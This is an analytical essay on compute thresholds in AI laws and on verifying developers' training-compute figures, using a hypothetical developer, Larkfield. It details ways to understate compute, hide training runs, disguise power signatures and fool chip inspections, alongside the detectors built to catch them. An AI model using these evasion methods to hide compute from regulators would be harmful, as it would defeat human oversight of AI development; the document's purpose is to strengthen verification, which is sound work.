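California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, as well as a report on each new frontier model at release. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, but none of these documents has to include a compute count.

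The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer has followed its framework. It does not require anyone to file a compute count, and it does not specifically ban a false one.

This leaves the state with little to audit. Suppose Larkfield left the 20 million accelerator-hours out of its tally and concluded that its model was below 10^26. It would file nothing in California, so officials would have no false figure to find. The attorney general could still sue Larkfield for failing to publish a framework, but would first have to prove the true total without a filing to start from.

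According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), companies hold most of the technical expertise, so SB 53 trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and it gives government bodies a role in verifying what they claim. Those claims concern risks and safety practices, while the compute count that decides whether a company has to make any claims is taken on trust. Ziosi and colleagues list which companies the law should cover as one of the choices California still faces in implementing it.

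New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it now uses the same 10^26 threshold and revenue test. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The threshold again determines which developers are covered, but they do not have to report their compute totals. Illinois's SB 315 has a similar framework, according to Ziosi and colleagues, and adds yearly independent compliance audits from 2028.

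South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. Its safety duties apply to advanced systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, a threshold set by government decree. Developers must assess and reduce these systems' risks and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, but the act does not list a compute count among those results. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. For these duties, the fine applies to disobeying a ministry order, so a developer could submit a wrong figure without immediately risking a fine. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

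### Is compute a good trigger?

All these laws use training compute as a guide to risk. Heim and Koessler defend this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds*. More compute tends to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders can in principle check it. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, which cannot afford such large training runs. Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

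*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* makes much the same case, calling compute "objective and quantifiable" and verifiable after training. But it notes that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run. Without an agreed standard for what to count, two honest developers could report different totals for identical work.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues against current thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She points out that the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing, and that small models often outperform much larger ones. Developers can also improve a model with better data, or by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it, without adding much to the compute used in training. Hooker expects fixed thresholds to fail. If governments do use thresholds, she recommends updating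 them as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk.

Figures cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggest how quickly a fixed threshold can go out of date. Improvements in language-model algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that rate held from October 2023 to December 2026, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would need about 5 × 10^24 by the end of 2026, half the EU's threshold of 10^25. The compute used for leading models also grew four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024, a pace that takes developers from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in 17 to 20 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional, while efficient models with the capabilities that originally worried lawmakers can stay below it.

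Developers now spend far more compute on reinforcement learning after pre-training than they did when Heim and Koessler could treat later training as small. A count that stops at pre-training misses this compute, but the EU and California counts include it. The growth of reinforcement learning is therefore mainly a reason to define training compute broadly. It may even strengthen the case for thresholds, since a full count reflects capability gained this way.

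Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, is a harder case because the small model can gain much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. A defender of thresholds can reply that whoever trained the larger model would have crossed the threshold, but that reply is weaker if a different company, perhaps in another country, trained the small model.

Hooker's objections are convincing against treating any model below the threshold as safe. They are weaker against Heim and Koessler's proposal, which uses the threshold only to decide whose models to examine. But even a rough filter works only if officials can tell whether a company has crossed the threshold.

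### Do regulators receive figures at all?

| Rule | Compute trigger | What the rule requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Reports on training, security and tests; location and capacity of large clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
| BIS proposal | 10^26 operations in a training run | Quarterly notice that the developer crossed the threshold, then answers to questions | Never adopted |
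| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notification within two weeks; compute count in documentation, on request | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Safety framework, model reports and incident reports, with no compute count | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Safety framework and incident reports, with no compute count | Takes effect in January 2027 |
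| Illinois SB 315 | Framework similar to California's | Yearly independent audits of compliance | Audits begin in 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | Results of risk management, with no compute count | In force, with fines on hold |

Ansari surveyed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and concluded in April 2026 that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on self-reported compute figures. He found that none of them has an independent technical way to check that the figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant training run.

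Even the EU, which can demand documents and fine a developer for errors in them, does not require compute data from any source outside the developer's control. BIS could have inspected premises under the Defense Production Act, but its proposal set out only emails, questions and deadlines.

Of the EU, the US and the UK, only the EU clearly has a right to know a developer's total compute. The American order required a description of training activities, and it had been out of force for more than a year when Ansari's paper appeared. In the UK, according to Ansari, the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers, and he mentions no British rule on compute. The claim that all three governments rely on self-reported figures therefore goes too far, because it implies that all three receive such figures.

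Ansari also says the American order showed that reporting by cloud providers is feasible in practice. The evidence for that is thin, because the rule on foreign customers was still a proposal when the order ended, and BIS had sent its one survey to companies it had identified as model developers.

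## How is compute counted, and where can the count go wrong?

Developers have two standard ways to estimate the compute used in training, one based on the chips and the other on the model. With good records, the two usually give similar totals. The total varies more with which work is counted, and a developer near a threshold can gain a lot from that decision.

### The two formulas

Larkfield used the hardware method:

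training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

The model method needs no chip records:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words the model learns from. For each token, the model first makes a prediction in a step called the forward pass, which uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about four operations per parameter, twice as many as the forward pass, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

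The formula works unchanged for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the developer should count only those active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the formula to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for each token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold of 10^25. Counting all 400 billion parameters by mistake would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

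The formula also leaves out most of the computation for attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the others in a text. This computation grows with the length of the text but is usually a small part of the total. An independent study for the European Commission's research service (Erben and colleagues, 2025) found that the formula gives about 6% less than a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

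### Llama 3.1 405B, counted both ways

Meta published enough about this model for an outsider to try both methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same total. For the chips, Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page reproduces Meta's figure of 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100. That chip has a peak rate of 989 × 10^12 operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used:

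30,840,000 hours × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The second total is the work the chips would have done at their full rate. Dividing the first total by it gives a utilisation of about 35%, lower than the 38–43% that Meta reports.

Interruptions to training explain most of the gap between 41% utilisation and the 37% implied by the detailed calculation, which includes attention. Meta's paper reports that training stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, mostly because of faulty hardware, and that useful training filled a little over 90% of the elapsed time. If the chips achieved 41% while training and trained for 90% of the time, their overall utilisation would also be 37%.

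Without Meta's figures, an outsider would have to guess the utilisation. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, so someone who knew only the accelerator-hours could get the compute wrong by a factor of three. The table shows how different assumptions change the totals for Llama and Larkfield, including the 20 million hours that Larkfield left out.

| Assumed utilisation | Llama 3.1 405B, 30.84 million hours | Larkfield, 70 million hours |
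|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.7 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^25 |
| 35% | 3.8 × 10^25 | 8.8 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 4.4 × 10^25 | 1.01 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 5.5 × 10^25 | 1.26 × 10^26 |

The choice makes no legal difference for Llama, whose total stays between 10^25 and 10^26 throughout, but it determines whether the American laws apply to Larkfield. Larkfield's true total, at 40% utilisation, is just above 10^26. At 39%, it would be 9.8 × 10^25. Larkfield could therefore report every hour and still stay below the threshold by understating its utilisation by one percentage point.

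The peak rate needs checking too. Chips typically work twice as fast when the numbers they handle take up half as many bits, so a chip has several peak rates. Using the 8-bit rate for Llama's 16-bit training, while keeping utilisation the same, would double the model's compute total.

### Can one method check the other?

Erben and colleagues propose requiring developers to report both estimates, and would treat a large gap between them as a reason to investigate. Among 23 models with enough public information, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The gap varied a lot between models (standard deviation 0.68).

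This check probably wouldn't expose Larkfield. Suppose its model has 600 billion parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens. The model method gives 7.2 × 10^25, the same figure Larkfield reported. If an auditor found all 70 million accelerator-hours, the hardware method would give 1.01 × 10^26, which is 1.4 times as much. The two estimates commonly differ by that much for honest developers. If Larkfield left the extra training out of both estimates, there would be no gap.

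Erben and colleagues would combine the two estimates by taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product). For Larkfield that is 8.5 × 10^25, which is below the American thresholds even though the estimate from chip records is above them. The study's annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, which gives 8.4 × 10^25. Either average is reasonable when two honest estimates differ by chance, but averaging also roughly halves the effect of a deliberate omission.

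The two methods may not be independent. Engineers often work out utilisation from the model, by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations per token and dividing by the chips' peak rate. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses this approach for an earlier Meta model with 65 billion parameters. Each of its 2,048 chips processed about 380 tokens a second, which works out at 49% utilisation. Putting that 49% into the hardware formula cancels out the peak rate and leaves operations per token times tokens, which is the model method.

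Agreement between the two estimates would then show only that the token count is consistent with the hours and the speed. This check is still useful. At 380 tokens a second each, those chips need about 21 days to process 1.4 trillion tokens, so a claim to have done it in ten days would be false. An auditor would need utilisation measured on the chips to make a second estimate of the number of operations.

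### Which operations count?

The best-known industry rules come from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. Its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute recommends leaving out work that does not make the final model more capable. Erben and colleagues would instead include, by default, all computation that contributes directly to the final model's parameters, and allow exceptions only under clear criteria. In practice, the two sets of rules agree more than this difference suggests.

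One exclusion is recomputation done to save memory. During the forward pass, a model produces intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token, which raises the six in the formula to eight. A developer could therefore declare 10^25 FLOP when its chips had executed 1.33 × 10^25.

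The Frontier Model Forum would exclude these repeated operations because they save memory without improving the model, which is a good reason if the total is meant to indicate capability. But measurements taken on the chips would include the repeats, so an auditor would have to know how many there were before comparing those measurements with the reported total. Meta avoided the repeats for most of Llama 3's training by managing memory well enough to store the results.

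Both sets of rules count an operation as one operation whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues depart from this for models whose parameters take up only one bit each, suggesting that the six in the formula might fall to as little as 0.16. They derived that number from the energy each operation uses, not from the number of operations. A run that counts as 10^26 FLOP under the ordinary formula would then count as 2.7 × 10^24, below every threshold now in law. Counting actual operations, which they also recommend, would be safer.

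### Failed runs and the DeepSeek figure

Developers train many models they never release. The Frontier Model Forum would exclude discarded versions from the count because the final model does not explicitly contain information from them. Erben and colleagues agree, and compare such experiments to earlier research that benefits the whole field.

This exclusion makes little difference for small experiments. The trial runs that helped Meta choose Llama's size used between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each, so a hundred of the largest would add less than 3% to the total. Omitting a failed full-scale run could change the total much more. Suppose Larkfield's missing 20 million hours went into a version that it abandoned. If it then started again from scratch, both sets of rules would let it leave those hours out. If it continued from a saved copy of that version, the hours would belong in the total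 because they helped produce the final parameters. An auditor who found the hours would therefore need to know which saved copy, if any, the final model came from before calling the report false.

The best-known example of a narrow count is the Chinese developer DeepSeek's estimate of the cost of training its V3 model. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million accelerator-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The hours are plausible, since the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek reported using would supply them in 57 days. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the cost figure covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments. Others repeated the figure without that explanation, and many commentators took it as the cost of developing the model.

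### Data and answers from other models

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has produced. Generating it takes only forward passes, which use two operations per parameter for each token. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would use 8 × 10^23 FLOP to generate one trillion tokens, about 2% of Llama's training compute.

The share grows quickly if the developer discards most of the text it generates. For part of Llama 3's later training, Meta typically generated between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt and kept the best. If a developer kept one answer in 20 and wanted to end up with a trillion tokens, generating all the answers would take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which alone exceeds the EU threshold.

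Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, to avoid treating a company that generates its own data worse than one that buys the same data. They also doubt that an auditor could tell which parts of a dataset came from a model, or from which model. As they acknowledge, the EU's AI Act does count this compute, but that doesn't resolve their doubts about auditing it.

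Distillation shows how much such rules can matter. Suppose Larkfield trained a student model of 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, while a teacher model of 405 billion parameters processed the same tokens to show the student which continuations were likely. Training the student takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and running the teacher takes another 1.2 × 10^25. Training the teacher took about 3.8 × 10^25. The total is 6.3 × 10^24, 1.8 × 10^25 or 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on how much of the teacher's compute Larkfield includes.

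Erben and colleagues would choose the middle figure, which puts Larkfield above the EU threshold. They count the teacher's work when it produces signals specific to training the student, but not the teacher's own training. If the teacher had instead written ordinary text for the student to read, their rule on reusable data would exclude all of the teacher's work and put the student below the threshold. Developers would have a reason to prefer whichever form of teaching adds less to the count.

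### Reinforcement learning

The simple formula can miss most of the computation in reinforcement learning if the developer counts only the tokens used to update the model. Suppose a model generates ten solutions of equal length to each problem and is trained on one. For each token it is trained on, generating the ten solutions takes 20 operations per parameter and training takes six, so the formula counts less than a quarter of the total.

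AlphaGo Zero, which mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, is a more extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the search because the moves depended on the program's current state and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

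The hardware method counts this work automatically if it all happens on the developer's own chips. But it can't neatly separate activities that share a chip, so it works badly with rules that exclude some of them. This is one reason Erben and colleagues oppose excluding safety training. The same training can improve both safety and capability, so an auditor would have to decide which hours counted as safety training. Developers might still welcome the exemption, since it would avoid penalising work that reduces risk.

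Even a complete total may be a poor measure of capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns that an operation may improve a model more after pre-training than during it. If so, a total that counts both equally becomes less informative as later training grows.

### Combined models and separate companies

A developer can also build a model out of several existing ones. Suppose it joins ten models that each used 10^25 FLOP into a mixture-of-experts model and trains the result a little further. The Frontier Model Forum would count all the computation as belonging to a single model, which seems to mean a total of at least 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, or 10^25 FLOP, because joining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way but have seen no evidence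 that anyone does. The industry's rule is stricter and probably better for a regulator, because a developer can start using a loophole as soon as the rule is published.

The Forum is more lenient about versions of the same model. If several versions exceed a threshold, it would have the developer report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months. The developer could use its own evaluation to decide which was best.

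The compute used to make a model is harder to count when companies split the work. If a sister company of Larkfield generated the synthetic data or ran the teacher model, Larkfield's own chip records would not include that work. A rule could still require Larkfield to report it, but both Larkfield and the auditor would need the sister company's figures.

Both sets of rules also allow small omissions. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by a combined 5% at most, exclusive. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of work that adds up to less than 20% of the total. They argue that this is precise enough when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. But if the untracked work were also left out of the reported total, a developer that used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could report a little over 9.6 × 10^25. The allowance would do the least harm if developers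 had to include an estimate of the untracked work in the total.

### What records can settle

An auditor could find many errors in Larkfield's count from its records. Job logs and cloud bills would reveal omitted hours, and training logs would show how many tokens the model had processed. The training code would show the number format, which determines the right peak rate, and how often the software repeated the forward pass. Saved copies of the model would help show whether an abandoned run contributed to the final version.

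The auditor would need records of more than the declared runs. Erben and colleagues suggest accepting averages for a whole cluster, because with 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every half hour and logs for each chip would be unwieldy. Averages are good enough for estimating utilisation, but they don't reveal runs that the developer didn't declare. To find those, the auditor would have to account for all the hours that the chips were available. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this "compute accounting". *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses the same phrase for measuring how much compute a cloud customer's work consumed.

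Even with perfect records, two auditors could agree on every operation the teacher model carried out and still disagree about whether to include those operations in the student's total. Someone with legal authority has to decide such questions, and the EU has decided some of them, including whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. The Commission's guidelines also allow a 30% margin of error, so a developer heading for 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could estimate 9.8 × 10^24, just below the threshold, and still be within the margin.

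A regulator could avoid many of these disputes by asking for each part of the count separately. Larkfield would list the accelerator-hours for pre-training, later training, data generation, work by teacher models and large abandoned runs. The regulator could then apply its own definition and recalculate the total if the definition changed. Leaving out 20 million hours would also become riskier for Larkfield, because it could no longer claim that it had understood the rules differently.

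## Can a compute figure be checked without trusting the developer?

A regulator that doubted Larkfield's records could start from its chips instead. Compute accounting means working out how much computing a set of chips could have done in a given period, then subtracting the declared work that an auditor has verified. The remainder is capacity whose use is unexplained.

Suppose a developer has a cluster of 10,000 chips and the auditor examines 30 days:

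10,000 chips × 30 days × 24 hours = 7.2 million accelerator-hours

The developer declares 5.0 million hours of training and 1.4 million hours of running finished models for customers, and the auditor confirms both. The developer may say that the chips were idle or under repair for the remaining 0.8 million hours, but chips like Larkfield's, at 40% utilisation, could have done about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training in those hours.

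Counting hours can understate the gap, because a chip at 40% utilisation has spare capacity that a second job could partly use. The cluster's theoretical maximum for the month is 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the verified work ran at 40% utilisation, it used 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, leaving up to 1.7 × 10^25 unexplained. Real workloads never reach the theoretical maximum, though. If the auditor knew that no workload on this cluster could exceed 50% utilisation, the unexplained amount would shrink to 3.7 × 10^24. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists estimating the best achievable utilisation as an unsolved problem.

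Even the simple version would help in Larkfield's case. Its 20,000 chips needed 3,500 hours to supply the 70 million accelerator-hours it used, but it declared only 2,500 hours of work. The accounts would leave 1,000 hours of the whole cluster's time unexplained, and almost six weeks is hard to pass off as maintenance.

The subtraction works only if the auditor knows how many chips the developer has, whether the declared work ran and whether anything else did. A developer could cheat by deceiving the auditor about any one of these, so Baker and colleagues judge a verification system by its weakest check. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could eventually cover all three checks. Three layers rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on people: whistleblower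 programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues considered rival states monitoring each other's use of thousands of chips over months. They expect states could evade the equipment-based layers until much more research is done. The people-based layers need less preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A domestic regulator has an easier job than a foreign one, since it can demand records and prosecute people who forge them.

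### Records that other companies hold

If Larkfield rents its chips from Bastion Cloud, Bastion has its own record of which chips it allocated to Larkfield, for how long and at what price. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes regular audits of such records. The provider would use the hardware method to calculate a FLOP total for each customer, then compare the chip hours with its bills. If it could not measure utilisation, it would assume a standard value or estimate one from power use. It would report the totals twice a year.

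The result would be a second compute count from a company that did not train the model. It would reveal Larkfield's 70 million hours, but not what they were used for. A customer could also split its work across several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Bastion also owns shares in Larkfield, so an auditor should compare Bastion's allocation logs with bank payments and with the number of chips Bastion owns.

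Cloud records don't cover a developer that owns its chips, but an auditor could check sales records instead. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sells some directly and others through server makers, distributors and resellers. The auditor could choose a sample of serial numbers and trace each chip through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse receipts to the building where it should be.

Avellar and Grunewald consider this useful mainly against unsophisticated cheats, because people can forge documents and there are many small resellers. Their paper is about enforcing US export controls, and the government has better records of exports than of domestic sales. Export filings list what a company has shipped over time, but they don't show what is in a building today. Chips that an American developer installs in the United States don't appear in export filings, so a regulator would need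 the manufacturer's sales records.

### Finding the chips

An inspector can visit a data centre, check a sample of serial numbers against the records and confirm that the machines work. Auditors adopted a similar check for warehouses after McKesson. A 2026 criminal case suggests how this kind of check can fail. US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the American server maker Super Micro, including an executive and a senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection.

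These are allegations, but inspectors can take simple precautions against this kind of deception. They can check the identity of everyone they meet, look for tampered labels and switch the machines on. They can also verify a working chip's identity using a cryptographic key stored inside it, which is much harder to copy than a label.

Video inspections cost less than in-person ones but are easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate convincing live footage. Inspectors can make this harder by directing the camera and giving unexpected instructions.

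Inspectors could also ask the owner to send them chips. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, an official would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. A small sample can be enough. If an owner had secretly moved 5% of its chips, a request for 60 random chips would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. The disruption would also be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips. One study of 1,056 chips found that operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year.

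A chip can also help prove where it is. A trusted server at a known location sends it a message, and the chip signs its reply with its secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from a chip less than 1,000 kilometres away. Engineers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing the technology. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. A determined operator might distort the timings or take over one of the servers. The method also can't track chips in transit or storage, because a chip must be running and connected to reply.

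Avellar and Grunewald rate these methods as follows.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspections | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
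| Delay-based location checks | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Audits of cloud records | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

The ratings are the authors' judgement and have not been tested. "High" is meant for methods that even a well-resourced, state-linked buyer would struggle to evade. That rating seems generous for on-site inspections after the Super Micro case. The ratings also concern export controls, where the main question is where a chip is. Of the six methods, only audits of cloud records would measure how much computing a customer used.

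None of this helps much if the developer has a data centre that no one knows about. The International Atomic Energy Agency had a similar problem in Iraq. In its early years it relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1990s. It later began to consider a much broader range of information about each country.

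For data centres, that information can include satellite images and building permits, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to estimate the capacity of large sites. These sources don't require the developer's cooperation. Cooling equipment and grid connections limit how much power a site can use, which limits how many chips it can run. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a 30-megawatt site can run about 20,000 chips. An outsider could use that estimate to question a claim that the site held only 10,000. But the estimate depends on the type of chip, and a satellite image can't show whether the building is full. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers for reasons like these.

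### Did the declared work really run?

Even when the auditor knows how many chips a developer has, the developer can hide computing by overstating how much its legitimate work used. If Larkfield claimed that a job had taken 8 million accelerator-hours when it took 5 million, the auditor would wrongly count the other 3 million as explained.

An auditor could catch this by repeating part of the job. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. The auditor would take one saved copy, run the same code on the same data and compare the result with the next saved copy. The time the rerun took would show whether the declared hours were reasonable. Repeating 1% of the 50 million hours that Larkfield declared would take 500,000 accelerator-hours, or about three weeks on 1,000 accelerators.

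Larkfield would have to hand over its code, data and saved models, and the auditor would need chips that both sides trusted. Baker and colleagues list building clusters of such chips among the tasks still to do. They also want better tests for code and data designed to pass the check dishonestly. Repeating the same training can produce slightly different results, so the auditor would also need a rule for how much difference to accept.

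Re-running work can't reveal a job that the developer never declared. To find that, the auditor needs evidence of everything the chips did.

### How much can a power meter rule out?

Every operation uses energy, so the energy a data centre consumes sets an upper limit on how much computing it can have done. A meter on the power supply is outside the chips, so the developer's software can't alter the reading.

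Energy use is an imprecise measure of compute because some operations use much more energy than others. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. In a common 16-bit number format, an operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers involved. If the declared work used less energy than it plausibly could have, the developer could use the difference for hidden work without raising suspicion.

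The hidden work must satisfy two limits:

hidden operations ≤ spare energy ÷ energy per hidden operation

hidden operations ≤ spare chip time × fastest possible rate

Declaring more work lets the developer account for more energy use, but leaves less chip time for hidden work. The auditor's worst case is when declared work takes 42% of the chip's capacity. The energy and time limits then both allow hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's entire capacity in the declared number format. This figure can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a simpler format that runs twice as fast, so the remaining 58% of chip time is worth 0.58 × 2 = 1.16.

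That figure is an upper limit that assumes everything favours the cheat at once. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41. They also calculated that the upper limit falls to 0.059 if the auditor can re-run the declared work under the conditions it observed and the developer faces further restrictions.

Applied to the cluster of 10,000 chips, these fractions would mean the following for a 30-day period.

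| Case | Fraction of capacity | Hidden work |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit from total power alone | 1.16 | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Constructed schedule | 0.41 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Upper limit with re-running and the tightest restrictions | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

So total power alone could not rule out a hidden training run above the EU threshold of 10^25 operations within a month. Combining it with re-running could, although a developer that hid 1.5 × 10^24 operations a month would still pass 10^25 after seven months. The conversion to a cluster is rough because the researchers measured single chips, using the chip's built-in energy counter rather than an outside meter.

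### Can a power meter detect training?

A power meter can also detect the pattern of power use typical of training. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then use less power while they exchange results. This cycle takes about a second, so power use rises and falls fairly regularly. It is more irregular when the chips are serving customers.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. They tested it on five-minute series of simulated power readings. The operator had declared that it was serving customers, and the detector had to find a large training run being done instead. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector found at least 96% of runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. This required a meter that took at least two readings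 a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

The researchers then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Only one often beat the detector, and only in an extreme form. At its strongest, it hid training in 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the detector still caught 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. Watching for longer would not have caught most of the remaining 13%, because their readings looked too much like ordinary work.

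With the disguise, a small training experiment needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. At that rate, a developer would need 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP to get the benefit of a hidden 10^25 FLOP run. The experiment used a model with only 30 million parameters, so the extra compute needed for a frontier model could be quite different.

The main weakness is that all the power readings came from a simulation. Published measurements support the simulation's model of training, but the researchers had to devise their own model of serving customers and have not compared it with real data. Other regular workloads could set off the detector, and an operator could use batteries to smooth the rhythm. The meter would then have to go between the batteries and the chips.

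The method is best suited to a data centre that isn't supposed to train large models at all. Larkfield openly trains models, so the auditor would learn nothing new from an alarm at its data centre, but might learn something from the dates. If the rhythm lasted 146 days and Larkfield had declared 104 days of training, the auditor would know to ask about the other 42. If Larkfield ran the extra training alongside the declared work, the auditor could not tell from the rhythm alone how much compute each run used.

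### Sensors on individual chips

A sensor close to a chip gives more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier distinguished between training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data.

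Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but between 48% and 88% under the one that was hardest to detect. An extra rule raised that to at least 98%, but they wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so the improvement may not carry over to a new one.

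Chips already measure their own power, temperature and activity, so a regulator could use those readings instead of installing probes. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used such readings to detect training. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, the method's accuracy averaged 98.2% across 20 ways of disguising training but fell to 42.6% in the hardest case. A more basic problem is that the operator's software reports the readings. A better classifier would not stop that software from sending fake readings or replaying old ones from permitted work.

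Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a detector that learned what the declared work looked like and flagged anything else, rather than learning what training looks like. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200, using a model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was serving the model and sitting idle. He hid training episodes of five seconds to four minutes within it, and the detector found all 188 that he could score, typically after three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was serving the model for less than half an hour of that time and was idle for the rest.

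The detector depends on a good reference recording of the declared work. If the recording leaves out something the developer is allowed to do, the detector may raise constant alarms, which at least alert the auditor to a problem. A corrupt recording is more dangerous because there may be no such warning. When Kimpson added training to the recordings that set the alarm threshold, making up about 5% of the total, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and raised no alarms on declared work. An auditor can check for this by running some training to see whether the alarm goes off, but that test would have missed the problem here because the detector still recognised ordinary training. The auditor would need to supervise the original recording and test the detector with less obvious examples of training.

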